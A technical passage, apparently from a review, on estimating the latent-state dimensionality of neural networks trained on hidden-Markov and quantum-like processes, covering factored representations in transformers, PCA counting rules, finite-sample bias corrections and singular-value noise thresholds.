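The next token is 0 with probability 0.25 + 0.069*z* and 1 with probability 0.25 − 0.069*z*. The probabilities of tokens 2 and 3 depend on *x* in the same way. The state starts at the centre of the disc, (1, 0, 0), where all four tokens are equally likely. A 0 moves it to (1, 0, 0.275), and a second 0 moves it to (1, 0, 0.511), so repeated 0s make another 0 more likely. But if a 2 follows the first 0, the state becomes (1, 0.275, −0.264). The negative entry in the matrix for token 2 reverses the sign of *z*, so a 1 is now more likely than a 0.

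Riechers and colleagues describe the process as quantum because the disc is a slice through the Bloch ball, the set of possible states of one quantum bit. The sequences are still ordinary data that any computer can generate from the four matrices. Describing a full quantum bit would take four numbers, including a third coordinate, *y*, but this process never uses *y*.

No HMM with finitely many states can generate the Bloch Walk. The research group Simplex (2025) attributes the difference to what certainty means in each kind of model. An HMM's hidden states are mutually exclusive, and every belief is a mixture of finitely many certain beliefs. In the plane of the disc, those mixtures would fill a polygon with at most one corner per hidden state. The Bloch Walk's certain beliefs form the whole rim of the disc, so a polygon can only approximate it.

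The Moon process goes a step further. Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter (2024) devised it as a process that neither a finite HMM nor any finite quantum memory can generate. It has three tokens, a, b and c, and each a resets the state. After that, everything depends on one number *t*, which rises by 1 with each b and falls by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) with each c. Multiplying out the matrices that Riechers and colleagues used gives a state proportional to

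$$(e^{t},\;-1-t,\;-1)$$

and, before normalisation, the weight of another a is proportional to $e^t-1-t$. That expression is zero at *t* = 0 and positive everywhere else, so an a never directly follows an a. Since the logarithm of 2 is irrational, every combination of b's and c's gives a different *t*, and the number of distinct states is infinite. A linear machine has to carry three numbers, because $e^t$, *t* and 1 are linearly independent functions. A nonlinear machine could manage with *t* alone once the first a has appeared.

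### Networks trained on the Bloch Walk and the Moon process

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that regulate what they retain) and two simpler recurrent designs on these processes, with eight tokens of context. Every network had four layers of width 64. They joined the activations of all four layers into one vector and used linear regression to estimate the predictive vectors from it.

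The trained networks were compared with a classical approximation, an HMM whose state is the last three tokens, and with networks whose weights were still random. For the Bloch Walk, the HMM has 4³ = 64 states, which matches the width of a layer.

In both transformers and LSTMs, and on both processes, the root mean square error was lower for the three-number state than for either comparison. Riechers and colleagues plot these errors as bars without giving the values, on scales that run to 0.06 for the Bloch Walk and 0.08 for the Moon process. During training on the Bloch Walk, the error for the three-number state fell by more than 80 per cent from its level in the random network, while the fit to the classical approximation stayed poor.

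Errors for a target of three numbers and a target of 64 are hard to compare because the targets vary by different amounts. A second measure is less sensitive to this. For every pair of contexts, it compares the cosine of the angle between the two true vectors with the cosine of the angle between the two fitted vectors. The table gives the R² of that comparison for transformers and LSTMs.

| Process | States in the smallest HMM | Hankel rank | R², smallest linear state | R², three-token approximation |
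|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | 3 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | Infinite | 3 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Moon | Infinite | 3 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.36 |

This is good evidence that the networks do not use a separate direction for each recent context, but weaker evidence against finite HMMs in general. An HMM with hidden states spaced around the rim of the disc would have been a closer alternative to the Bloch Walk than a record of three tokens, but the comparison did not include one. An HMM needs infinitely many states to generate the Bloch Walk only if the sequences have unlimited length. There are 87,381 contexts of up to eight tokens, and an HMM with one state for each would generate all the networks' training data.

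The Bloch Walk has another weakness as a test. Its next-token probabilities determine *x* and *z* completely, and because they stay close to a quarter, their logarithms are almost linear in *x* and *z*. A transformer ends in a linear map to those logarithms, so any transformer that predicts the next token well must have something close to the disc in its final layer, whether or not it represents the more distant future. A fourth process in the same study, FRDN, avoids this problem. It has only two tokens, so its next-token distribution has one free number, but its smallest linear state has four numbers, three of them free. All four network designs fitted that state better than the comparisons.

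As on Mess3, the regression took its number of dimensions from the process, so none of these fits estimates that number. They do show that hidden states are the wrong unit for some networks. For the Bloch Walk, an estimator of the number of discrete states would have no correct value to converge on.

### Processes that run side by side

Larger gaps appear when a sequence combines several processes. Suppose two processes run in parallel, and each token reports one symbol from each. If the processes are independent, the probability of a joint future is the probability of the first part times the probability of the second. Each factor is linear in its own predictive vector, with coefficients *c* and *d* that depend on the future:

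$$\Big(\sum_i \eta_i c_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j \mu_j d_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}(\eta_i\mu_j)(c_i d_j)$$

The right-hand side is linear in the products $\eta_i\mu_j$, and a linear machine has to keep track of all of them. If the two vectors have *m* and *n* entries, there are *mn* products. The Hankel matrix gives the same count, because the joint table contains every product of an entry from one table with an entry from the other, so its rank is the product of the two ranks.

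Five processes of rank 3 therefore have a joint rank of 3⁵ = 243. Normalisation fixes one of the joint state's 243 numbers, so the state varies in 242 dimensions. A network could instead keep the five predictive vectors separate and multiply them only when it makes a prediction. Each vector has two free numbers, so this takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Shai and colleagues call the first the joint representation and the second the factored representation.

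The smallest example has two processes with two hidden states each. If the belief in the first state is *p* for one process and *q* for the other, the joint belief is

$$\big(pq,\;p(1-q),\;(1-p)q,\;(1-p)(1-q)\big)$$

These four numbers add up to one, so they vary in three dimensions. But all the points lie on a curved surface, and *p* and *q* are enough to locate any of them. The joint representation includes the surface and the space around it, whereas the factored one flattens the surface into a square.

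The flattening loses no information as long as beliefs stay on the surface. They stay there if every token's matrix is a product with one factor for each process, because each factor then updates only the belief about its own process. The processes need not be fully independent. The factor for one process may depend on the symbols the others have just emitted, since the observer has seen those symbols too.

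Dimensions multiply only when the processes run at the same time. *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, by Ray, Riechers and Shai, studies a sequence that comes from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings, when the observer does not know which. The combined HMM has 3 + 3 = 6 hidden states, with no moves between the two groups, and the observer's beliefs about them vary in five dimensions. Tracking the processes separately would also take five numbers, two for each process and one for the probability that the first is active.

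They trained a transformer on such sequences. A linear fit to the six-state beliefs reached an R² of about 0.985 on new contexts, against 0.45 for an untrained network. The next-token distribution has only two free numbers, so the network was again representing differences that affect only later predictions. Fewer dimensions accounted for most of the variance in the activations when the tokens clearly indicated one of the two processes, so the dimension count for the same network can differ between ambiguous and clear contexts.

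### Five processes in one transformer

Shai and colleagues designed their five-process experiment to test whether a transformer uses the joint or the factored representation. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks in parallel and gave each combination of symbols its own token, which made a vocabulary of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens plus a start marker. The tokens were arbitrary integers that didn't show which symbol came from each process, so the network could learn to separate the processes only from statistical regularities.

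The main network had four layers and a residual stream of width 120, and it read sequences of eight tokens. Linear regression on its activations recovered the predictive vectors of all five processes, so the activations contained that information. This result does not distinguish the two representations, because both allow such a fit.

The spread of the activations does distinguish a factored representation from a joint one. To account for 95 per cent of the variance, a factored representation would need ten principal components and a joint one would need 135 (fewer than its 242 dimensions, because the variance is spread very unevenly across them). In the final layer, the number needed was about 100 before training, dropped below ten early in training, and then settled at 11.

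A stream of width 120 cannot hold 135 dimensions, so this result alone could reflect a lack of space. Shai and colleagues therefore trained networks up to 480 wide, in which the whole joint representation would fit, and the activations still followed the factored prediction. Using contexts of 33 and 101 tokens made no meaningful difference. When each process depended on the symbols of those before it in a chain, the number of components was again about ten.

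To see how the five parts fit together, they held the symbols of four processes fixed, varied those of the fifth, and subtracted the average for each fixed setting, which left only the variation due to the fifth. Repeating this for every process gave five sets of directions. The dimensions of the five sets added up to 14, while all the data together needed 12. At the start of training, the sum was far larger than the combined figure, so the processes shared most of their directions. Some of the excess over ten comes from the Bloch Walks, whose variation spread over as many as four components each.

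The near-agreement of 14 and 12 shows only that the sets have few directions in common, though Shai and colleagues take it as a sign that the sets are at right angles. Two lines ten degrees apart also span two dimensions. Their second measure tests the angles by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, which gives 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 when the larger contains the smaller. During training this overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the first two components of each, which is where the predictive vectors should be. Levinson later recovered five such components without labels, with a mean R² of 0.61.

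Another count from the same network comes to 12 for a different reason. The matrix that turns tokens into their initial vectors had about 12 non-negligible singular values. An alphabet of three symbols has two free dimensions and an alphabet of four has three, so three alphabets of the first size and two of the second need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. This count depends on the sizes of the alphabets and would be 12 even if the processes had no memory.

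### How ten dimensions can produce a table of rank 243

The main network has to turn about ten dimensions of activations into predictions whose table has a rank of 243. A table of next-token probabilities alone, with a row for each context and a column for each of the 432 tokens, already has this rank, because the next-symbol probabilities in each of the five processes determine that process's predictive vector. The next-token probabilities cannot be linear in the final layer's 120 activations, since the table's rank would then be at most 121.

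The exponential at the end of the transformer removes this limit. The probability of a token is a product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, each depending on one symbol. A table of these logarithms has a rank of at most 13, one for a constant and 12 for the free dimensions of the alphabets. The network only needs to produce the sums, because the exponential turns them into products. The rectified linear unit had the same role in the modulo-10 counter, where it turned two dimensions into a table of rank 10.

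### Recurrent networks

The result was less clear in recurrent networks. In a plain recurrent network of width 32, ten components explained about 95 per cent of the variance, as in the transformers. At width 64 it took about 16, and the cumulative variance curve no longer had a clear bend. LSTMs had a similarly smooth curve at width 32.

The joint representation could not fit in 64 numbers, so the extra dimensions are not a step towards it. It could fit in a recurrent network of width 256, but the curve there was still much closer to the factored prediction. Regression also found all five predictive vectors in every network. The networks therefore held the same information about the same processes, but the count at 95 per cent changed with their design and width. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the architectures themselves or from how they train.

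### Noise that ties the processes together

The factored representation is exact only while beliefs about the different processes remain independent. Shai and colleagues broke this condition by replacing a fraction ε of the tokens with random ones.

Suppose that two processes each have a hidden bit and that all four combinations are equally likely. A token normally shows both bits, but one time in five a random token takes its place. An observer who sees the token for 11 should give 11 a probability of 0.85 and each of the other combinations 0.05. Each bit on its own is then 1 with probability 0.9. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.81 for 11 and 0.01 for 00, instead of the correct 0.85 and 0.05. The error arises because multiplying treats the bits as independent, but they are linked by the token, which was either genuine and right about both bits or random and uninformative about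 both.

With noise, ten numbers are no longer enough for the best predictions, and the lossless state can need as many as 242. The Hankel rank does not reflect this change. The noisy process also has matrices of size 243, so its rank is still at most 243.

The team trained networks at noise levels from 0.1 to 50 per cent. At every level, the activations contracted to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps and later spread into more. Up to 5 per cent noise, the final result was almost the same as without noise. From 10 per cent upwards, the networks ended with noticeably more dimensions, though even at 50 per cent the curve of accumulated variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

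Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inherent bias toward factored representations, which only sustained pressure from the training loss overcomes. The early contraction fits that account, but it would also occur if training made the largest improvements first, because tracking each process separately brings most of the gain in prediction and the correlations between processes add a smaller correction. The final dimensions are also hard to interpret for networks of width 120, which are too narrow to represent the full joint state. An estimator applied to a network partway through training can give an unambiguous count of ten when the process requires many more.

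For the noiseless process, a Hankel rank of 243 and a span of about ten are both correct. The rank is the number of values a linear machine must carry to give every sequence its exact probability. It is a property of the process, so it is the same for the transformer, the LSTM and any other network that has learned the process perfectly. The span is the number of directions that one network's activations occupy at one layer, for a chosen cutoff and set of contexts. An exact weighted automaton that replaces the transformer therefore needs at least 243 states, while someone searching the transformer's residual stream for the five beliefs should expect to find them in about ten directions.

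## How many dimensions the activations span: principal component analysis

The count of about ten directions in the five-process transformer came from principal component analysis (PCA), with a cutoff at 95 per cent of the variance. PCA is the usual first step because it needs only the activations. But it produces a list of variances, and turning that list into a single count requires a rule. Common rules can give counts that differ by a factor of three or more for the same list. The counts also depend on the scale of the activations and on how many contexts the experimenter ran.

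### From the covariance matrix to a list of variances

Suppose we run a network on *P* contexts and record the *Q* activations of one layer each time. This gives a matrix Φ with a row for each context and a column for each unit. Subtracting each column's mean gives the centred matrix *X*, and the covariance matrix is

$$C=\frac{1}{P}X^\top X$$

Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how far each pair of units rises and falls together.

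The variance along a unit vector *u* is $u^\top Cu$. The first principal component is the direction that maximizes this variance. It satisfies $Cu=\lambda u$, so it is an eigenvector of *C*, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue λ. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones, and it has the next largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues equal the squared singular values of *X*, divided by *P*.

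For example, suppose two units each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4. The first component, along which both units rise equally, has eigenvalue 9. The second, along which one rises as much as the other falls, has eigenvalue 1. The total variance is still 10, but the first component accounts for nine-tenths of it.

Subtracting the means can make an important difference to the dimension count. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, reports smaller counts for text embeddings without centring, because the shared mean direction dominates the eigenvalues.

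### The rules and one list of eigenvalues

Take a layer of ten units whose eigenvalues, as percentages of the total variance, are

50, 30, 10, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5.

**A variance cutoff** keeps the smallest number of leading components that together reach a chosen share of the total variance. The running totals here are 50, 80, 90, 94, 96, 97, 98, 99, 99.5 and 100 per cent, so it keeps three components at a cutoff of 90 per cent, five at 95 and eight at 99.

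**The elbow** is the point where a plot of the eigenvalues stops falling steeply and flattens out. On an ordinary plot of this list, the sharpest bend is at the third value, so we keep the two components before it. On a logarithmic plot, the sharpest bend is at the sixth value, so we keep five. Eyraud and Ayache used a fixed slope threshold, which made their choice of rank repeatable, but they still had to choose the threshold.

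**The participation ratio** is a soft count that needs no cutoff:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is exactly *K* if *K* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. For this list of eigenvalues, it is 10,000/3,523.5, or 2.8. Small disturbances barely change it. Changing one entry in the earlier matrix of three beliefs raised the matrix's rank to 3, but the participation ratio of its squared singular values is still 2.00.

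**The effective rank** uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. Write $p_i$ for each eigenvalue's share of the total. Then

$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

This also equals *K* for *K* equal eigenvalues, and it is 3.8 for the list. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in *The Effective Rank* as a real-valued extension of the rank, because algorithms have trouble minimising a quantity that can only be a whole number.

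Papers define the effective rank in two ways, so a published value is hard to interpret without its formula. *Effective Rank Analysis and Regularization for Enhanced 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2024) gives Roy and Vetterli's formula, which uses shares of the singular values, while *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes it with shares of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots of the eigenvalues makes the shares more even, so the singular-value version gives 7.1 instead of 3.8.

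| Rule | Count on the list | Count after multiplying the first coordinate by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow, ordinary plot | 2 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 90 per cent of variance | 3 | 1 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 3.8 | 1.07 |
| 95 per cent of variance | 5 | 1 |
| Elbow, logarithmic plot | 5 | 1 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 99 per cent of variance | 8 | 1 |
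| Exact rank | 10 | 10 |

The participation ratio and the eigenvalue version of the effective rank belong to one family, which ecologists know as Hill's numbers:

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,s}\Big)^{1/(1-s)}$$

Setting *s* to 2 gives the participation ratio, letting it approach 1 gives the effective rank, and letting it approach 0 gives the exact rank. As *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) explains, a smaller *s* gives small values more influence. The participation ratio therefore never exceeds the effective rank, and the gap widens when there is a long tail of small eigenvalues.

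### What each rule is sensitive to

Suppose one direction holds 90 per cent of the variance and ten others hold 1 per cent each. The participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is 1.7, while the 99 per cent cutoff keeps ten components. If the ten weak directions carry most of the network's information about the past, the participation ratio and effective rank miss nearly all of it.

Cutoffs have the opposite weakness, because they can count many weak background directions. If ten equal directions hold 94 per cent of the variance and a thousand more share the other 6 per cent equally, a 90 per cent cutoff gives the sensible answer of ten, but a 95 per cent cutoff gives 177 and a 99 per cent cutoff gives 844. For the same variances, the participation ratio is 11.3 and the effective rank is 16.5. A fixed percentage works only if it happens to separate the strong directions from the background.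 Rules that derive the cutoff from a model of the noise are designed to make that separation.

No setting of these rules is right for both cases, because the eigenvalues alone do not show whether a weak direction is part of the state or the background.

### Dependence on scale

If each principal component in the ten-unit layer is a single unit, we can multiply the first unit's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing what the next layer receives. The network then makes the same predictions from the same information, but the unit's variance rises from 50 to 5,000 and now accounts for 99 per cent of the total. The last column of the table shows that every count changes except the exact rank.

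A common precaution is to divide each unit by its standard deviation first, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix. Del Giudice (2020) defines effective dimensionality, for either the covariance or the correlation matrix, as the number of independent dimensions of equal variance that would be equivalent to the data. Rescaling a unit does not change its correlations, but rotating the axes does. The two units with variance 5 and covariance 4 have a participation ratio of 1.22, with or without standardising. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees to lie along the principal components, the covariance version stays at 1.22, but the correlation version rises to 2 because the new coordinates are uncorrelated and standardising gives them equal variance.

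A PCA count depends on how a network scales its state, which makes it an awkward measure of the number of latent states. The Hankel matrix determines the smallest predictive state only up to an invertible linear map, and such a map can turn the nonzero eigenvalues of the state's covariance into any other list of positive values of the same length. Two networks could therefore carry the same three-number state but have participation ratios of 1.01 and 3. Comparing the PCA counts of two networks assumes that they scale their states in similar ways.

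### Bias from small samples

Even with the rule and the scale fixed, the count depends on the amount of data. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out this dependence for the participation ratio. They treat the data as a random sample of *P* inputs and *Q* units from a much larger matrix, and ask how the sample's participation ratio compares with that of the whole. Approximately,

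$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\text{truth}}$$

With 200 inputs, 100 units and a true value of 50, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the estimate is about 29.

The derivation ignores centring and assumes that the true value is large and that all inputs and all units have about the same overall strength. Uneven strengths make the effective sample smaller. If a few inputs have such large activations that the 200 inputs are equivalent to only 50, the same calculation gives an estimate of 20.

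The bias hardly changes the estimate for a small state but can halve it for a large one. If an experimenter records every unit of a layer, the bias comes only from the limited number of inputs. With 200 inputs, a true value of 10 is estimated as 9.5 and a true value of 242 as 110. An estimate within 10 per cent of the true value requires about nine times as many inputs as dimensions, or roughly 2,200 for the larger state.

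Switching to a variance cutoff does not avoid the problem. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, studied recordings of 125 to 520 neurons at a time from the visual cortex of mice. They write the participation ratio in terms of the covariance matrix's entries:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{N}{1+v^2+(N-1)(m^2+s^2)}$$

*N* is the number of neurons, *v* is the spread of their variances, and *m* and *s* are the mean and spread of their covariances, with *v*, *m* and *s* each divided by the average variance. In the two-unit example, *v* and *s* are 0 and *m* is 0.8, which again gives 1.22. As *N* grows, the ratio rises and then levels off at 1/(*m*² + *s*²), which happens by a few thousand neurons in the paper's data. Counts based on explained variance depended on *N* in a very similar way.

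Dahmen and colleagues used the formula to extrapolate from 275 neurons to 10,000. On separate recordings of 10,000 neurons, the true value was on average within one standard deviation of the extrapolated one.

### Why coinciding indices cause the bias

Chun and colleagues correct the estimate directly instead of extrapolating. To see how, define the similarity of two inputs as the average, over all units, of the product of their activations. Rescale so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. Leaving centring aside, the participation ratio is then

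$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{\text{average squared similarity of two random inputs}}$$

The more dimensions the activations occupy, the less similar the activations for two random inputs tend to be. If the true number of dimensions is 50, their average squared similarity is 0.02.

Two random draws from a large population are almost never the same input. But a sample of 200 inputs makes 40,000 ordered pairs, and 200 of these pair an input with itself, giving a similarity of 1. They raise the average similarity to 0.995 × 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.0249, which lowers the estimate from 50 to about 40.

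The units have the same effect. Squaring a similarity multiplies a sum over units by itself, so it produces a term for every pair of units α and β:

$$\Phi_{i\alpha}\,\Phi_{j\alpha}\,\Phi_{i\beta}\,\Phi_{j\beta}$$

If α and β are different units, positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the average is 0.02. If they are the same unit, every term is a square, so nothing cancels, and the average is 1. With 100 units, one pair in a hundred consists of a unit and itself, so the average squared similarity of two different inputs becomes 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.0298. Including the pairs that match an input with itself raises the average to about 0.0347, and the estimate falls to 29.

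The corrected estimator leaves these terms out by averaging only over pairs of different inputs and pairs of different units, in both the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio. Centring adds terms that involve three or four inputs, which must also all be different, so the method needs at least four inputs. *Sample-size invariant measure of dimensionality*, the PyPI page for the estimator's software, advises against subtracting the means beforehand. A mean computed from the sample depends on every row, so subtracting it makes the rows dependent on one another.

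The numerator and the denominator are then each correct on average, but their ratio still has some bias because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Chun and colleagues find that this remaining bias is usually small. It grows in proportion to the true value, while the bias they remove grows roughly with the square of that value.

They also offer a version that corrects only for the sampling of inputs, which is the right one when the data include every unit of the layer. The choice makes little difference in a wide network. But in a layer of 64 units, the width of many of the transformers trained on HMMs, the full correction would treat those units as a sample from an infinite layer and raise a true value of 10 to nearly 12.

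### The test on a language model

On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimator estimated the number correctly over a wide range of sample sizes. The true number is unknown for a language model, so Chun and colleagues could check only whether the estimate stayed the same as the sample grew.

They used the base version of Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese, Turkish and Kazakh. For each sentence they recorded the 4,096 activations at the last token. They estimated the dimensionality separately for each language and averaged the results, then repeated this on random subsets of the sentences, drawing 50 subsets of each size.

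The uncorrected estimate for the last layer rose with the number of sentences, and correcting for units alone did not help. Correcting for inputs made the estimate nearly constant. Chun and colleagues show the dimensionalities only in plots, but the approximate law indicates roughly how large the bias is. If the true value were 100, the uncorrected estimate would be about 81 with all 483 sentences and 32 with 48.

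In a comparison of layers using 48 sentences, dimensionality rose towards the middle of the network and fell again towards the end. The uncorrected estimates were much too low but followed the same overall pattern, so biased estimates can still be used to rank layers even when the individual values are useless.

Even a stable estimate is specific to a particular set of inputs. The input sentences differ in topic, vocabulary and grammar, and the count includes variation from all three. Chun and colleagues provide weights to correct for over-represented inputs, but the experimenter must first decide which distribution of inputs the estimate should describe.

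### Noise and the second trial

Too few inputs lower the participation ratio, but noise raises it, because independent noise adds variance in every direction. In the corrected estimator, noise inflates only the numerator, where each activation is multiplied by itself. If the noise has as much variance as the signal, the numerator is four times too large, and a true value of 50 is estimated as 200. The synthetic test barely tested this effect, since its noise had a variance of 0.2, compared with 50 for the signal.

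The remedy is to record every input twice and replace each square with the product of the two recordings:

$$\Phi_{i\alpha}^2\;\longrightarrow\;\Phi^{(1)}_{i\alpha}\,\Phi^{(2)}_{i\alpha}$$

Squared noise is always positive, but the product of two independent noise terms averages to zero. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) uses this to remove noise from distances between patterns of brain activity.

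Noise that the two trials share does not cancel. If every pair of trials shares the same amount of noise, averaging over pairs does not reduce the resulting error. Chun and colleagues' statement that averaging over all pairs of *N* trials reduces this error by a factor of *N* therefore cannot hold in general. More trials help if trials further apart in time share less noise, as they would with a slow drift.

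A trained network's activations, like its outputs, normally have no such noise, so a second run on the same input gives the same activations and the correction changes nothing. Adding random noise inside the network would make the two runs differ, but the correction would then remove only the noise the experimenter had added. A second run is useful only if the runs differ in something the experimenter does not want to count.

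In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) places each of many tokens at a fixed position in a set of contexts and averages each token's activations separately over two halves of the set. Computing the participation ratio from the covariances between the two sets of averages removes the accidental influence of particular contexts. Oskin measured this ratio in the early layers of eight networks with the GPT-2 small architecture, which has a width of 768. It was 98 to 107 for the five networks that trained successfully and 30 to 46 for the three that did not.

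That choice suits a question about tokens, but it would discard the latent states being counted, because a latent state is a summary of the context.

Two networks trained from different random starting weights could also serve as two trials. Their units do not correspond, so multiplying unit by unit would be meaningless, but the singular values of the covariances between the two layers stay the same if either network's axes rotate. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) tests a related method on two sets of observations of the same hidden variables. It trains encoders with 64 outputs and takes the participation ratio of the covariances between the two sets of outputs. The ratio exactly matched the number of hidden variables when they were Gaussian and mapped nonlinearly into 500 dimensions. An exact match requires all the singular values that the ratio counts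 to be equal, which is unlikely in a trained language model. Two networks would also share more than the latent state, including any mistakes that both had learned.

The closest equivalent of a repeated trial would be two different contexts that lead to the same latent state. In the exclusive-or process, many contexts lead to each of the 36 beliefs, and any difference in activations between contexts that share a belief reflects something other than that belief. Pairing contexts by their true beliefs requires knowing the process, but an experimenter could instead pair contexts after which the network gives nearly the same probabilities to many futures.

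## Telling signal from noise in a list of singular values

A cutoff at 95 per cent of the variance is not adjusted for the size of the noise. Statisticians have rules that make this adjustment by working out which singular values pure noise would produce and keeping only values larger than those. The rules assume that errors are random and independent, which is reasonable for brain recordings but a poor assumption for most trained networks.

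### Three kinds of noise

The word "noise" can refer to randomness in the process, to errors of sampling or measurement, or to a network's imperfect learning.

The network has to model the randomness in a process such as Mess3, and random tokens can enlarge the state, as they did in the five-process experiment. No threshold can remove this randomness, because the exact probabilities include it.

Sampling adds another kind of error. Someone who can see a model's text but not its probabilities has to estimate each entry of the Hankel matrix from how often a sequence occurs. With 10,000 sampled sequences, an estimate of a probability of one third has a standard error of about 0.005. Electrodes and other instruments also add measurement errors. Spectral thresholds are designed for errors like these, which are roughly independent from entry to entry.

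Errors from imperfect learning do not shrink with more queries, and they can have a pattern. If every entry of a 100-by-100 table is too high by 0.01, the error is a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 1. Independent random errors of the same typical size would have no singular value much above 0.2. A threshold designed for random errors would therefore keep the patterned error as if it were a real direction, because it removes only learning errors whose singular values fall below it.

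A network's activations normally have no measurement error, and running too few contexts can't add a direction in which they never vary.

### How far an error can move a singular value

One bound holds for errors of every kind. Write the observed table as the true table *X* plus an error *N*. Weyl's inequality states that

$$|\sigma_k(X+N)-\sigma_k(X)|\le\|N\|$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the *k*th largest singular value and ‖*N*‖ is the largest singular value of the error.

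The bound follows from the Eckart–Young theorem, by which $\sigma_k(X)$ is the distance from *X* to the nearest matrix of rank *k* − 1. Adding *N* changes the distance to any particular matrix by at most ‖*N*‖, so it changes the shortest distance by at most ‖*N*‖ too.

In the matrix of three beliefs, changing one entry from 2 to 2.1 added an error with ‖*N*‖ = 0.1, and no singular value moved by more than about 0.07.

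Weyl's bound can prove that a rank is at least a certain size. The smallest singular value of the three-by-three table for Mess3 is 0.046. If we measure that value and know that no entry is wrong by more than 0.01, then ‖*N*‖ is at most 0.03 and the true value is at least 0.016, so the rank is three. The bound cannot show that a rank is small, because with the same error, a measured value of 0.02 would be consistent with a true value of zero or 0.05.

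### The noise bulk and its edge

If each entry of an *n*-by-*n* table is wrong by up to δ, the largest singular value of the error matrix, ‖*N*‖, can be as large as *n*δ. It reaches *n*δ when every error has size δ and the same sign. Independent errors partly cancel, so ‖*N*‖ grows only with the square root of *n*.

If the entries of a large *n*-by-*n* matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its singular values spread out between 0 and about 2σ√*n*. This spread is the noise bulk, and its upper end is the bulk edge. For an *m*-by-*n* matrix, the edge is at about σ(√*m* + √*n*).

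The eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix have a similar bulk, which the Marčenko–Pastur law describes. *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series* (Yao, 2011) gives the range for data with five times as many observations as coordinates. If every coordinate is independent noise with variance 1, the true variance is 1 in every direction, but the sample eigenvalues run from 0.306 to 2.094, so the largest is almost seven times the smallest.

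The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) therefore recommends counting the eigenvalues beyond the upper edge. It also warns that the noise variance may be unknown or differ between directions, which makes the standard edge the wrong cutoff.

### The weakest direction that can be seen

Now add one real direction to a square matrix of noise. Let *x* be its singular value without the noise, in units of √*n* σ, so that the bulk edge is at 2. In a large matrix, the observed singular value is

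$$y=\begin{cases}x+1/x & \text{if }x>1\\ 2 & \text{if }x\le 1\end{cases}$$

Noise therefore inflates the singular values of strong directions and hides weak directions. If *x* is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at the edge, as if the matrix contained only noise. The singular vectors are also nearly at right angles to the true direction, so they can't be used to find it. This change at *x* = 1 is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

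A direction just above the limit can be detected, but the observed direction is far from the true one. The squared cosine of the angle between them is 1 − 1/*x*², so at *x* = 1.1 they are 65 degrees apart.

For a rectangular matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *n* is larger, the limit is (*m*/*n*)^(1/4) instead of 1, as *Compact and Infinite-Order Error Analysis for Null-Space SVD Estimation* (2026) explains. The limit therefore falls slowly as we add observations. Suppose we record 64 units, each with independent noise of variance 1. With 6,400 observations, a real direction is visible if it adds a variance of more than 0.1. Lowering that variance threshold to 0.01 takes 640,000 observations.

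### The rule of Gavish and Donoho

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3*, looked for the best threshold for cleaning a noisy matrix. Their method keeps the components whose singular values exceed the threshold and sets the others to zero. The best threshold minimizes the squared error between the result and the true matrix, summed over all entries.

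For a square matrix, the calculation compares two errors. Dropping a real direction of strength *x* loses all of it, an error of *x*². Keeping it means using the observed strength *y* and the observed singular vectors, which both point slightly the wrong way. Each has a cosine of √(1 − 1/*x*²) with the true vector, so the error is

$$y^2+x^2-2xy\Big(1-\frac{1}{x^2}\Big)=2+\frac{3}{x^2}$$

after substituting *y* = *x* + 1/*x*. The two errors are equal when

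$$x^4-2x^2-3=(x^2-3)(x^2+1)=0$$

which gives *x* = √3. A direction of that strength appears at √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, or about 2.309. The rule is therefore to keep singular values above 2.309√*n* σ.

Directions with strengths between 1 and √3 appear above the noise, but the rule discards them:

| True strength *x* | Observed value | Error if kept | Error if dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 4.08 | 1.44 | Dropped |
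| 1.5 | 2.17 | 3.33 | 2.25 | Dropped |
| 1.7 | 2.29 | 3.04 | 2.89 | Dropped |
| 2.5 | 2.90 | 2.48 | 6.25 | Kept |

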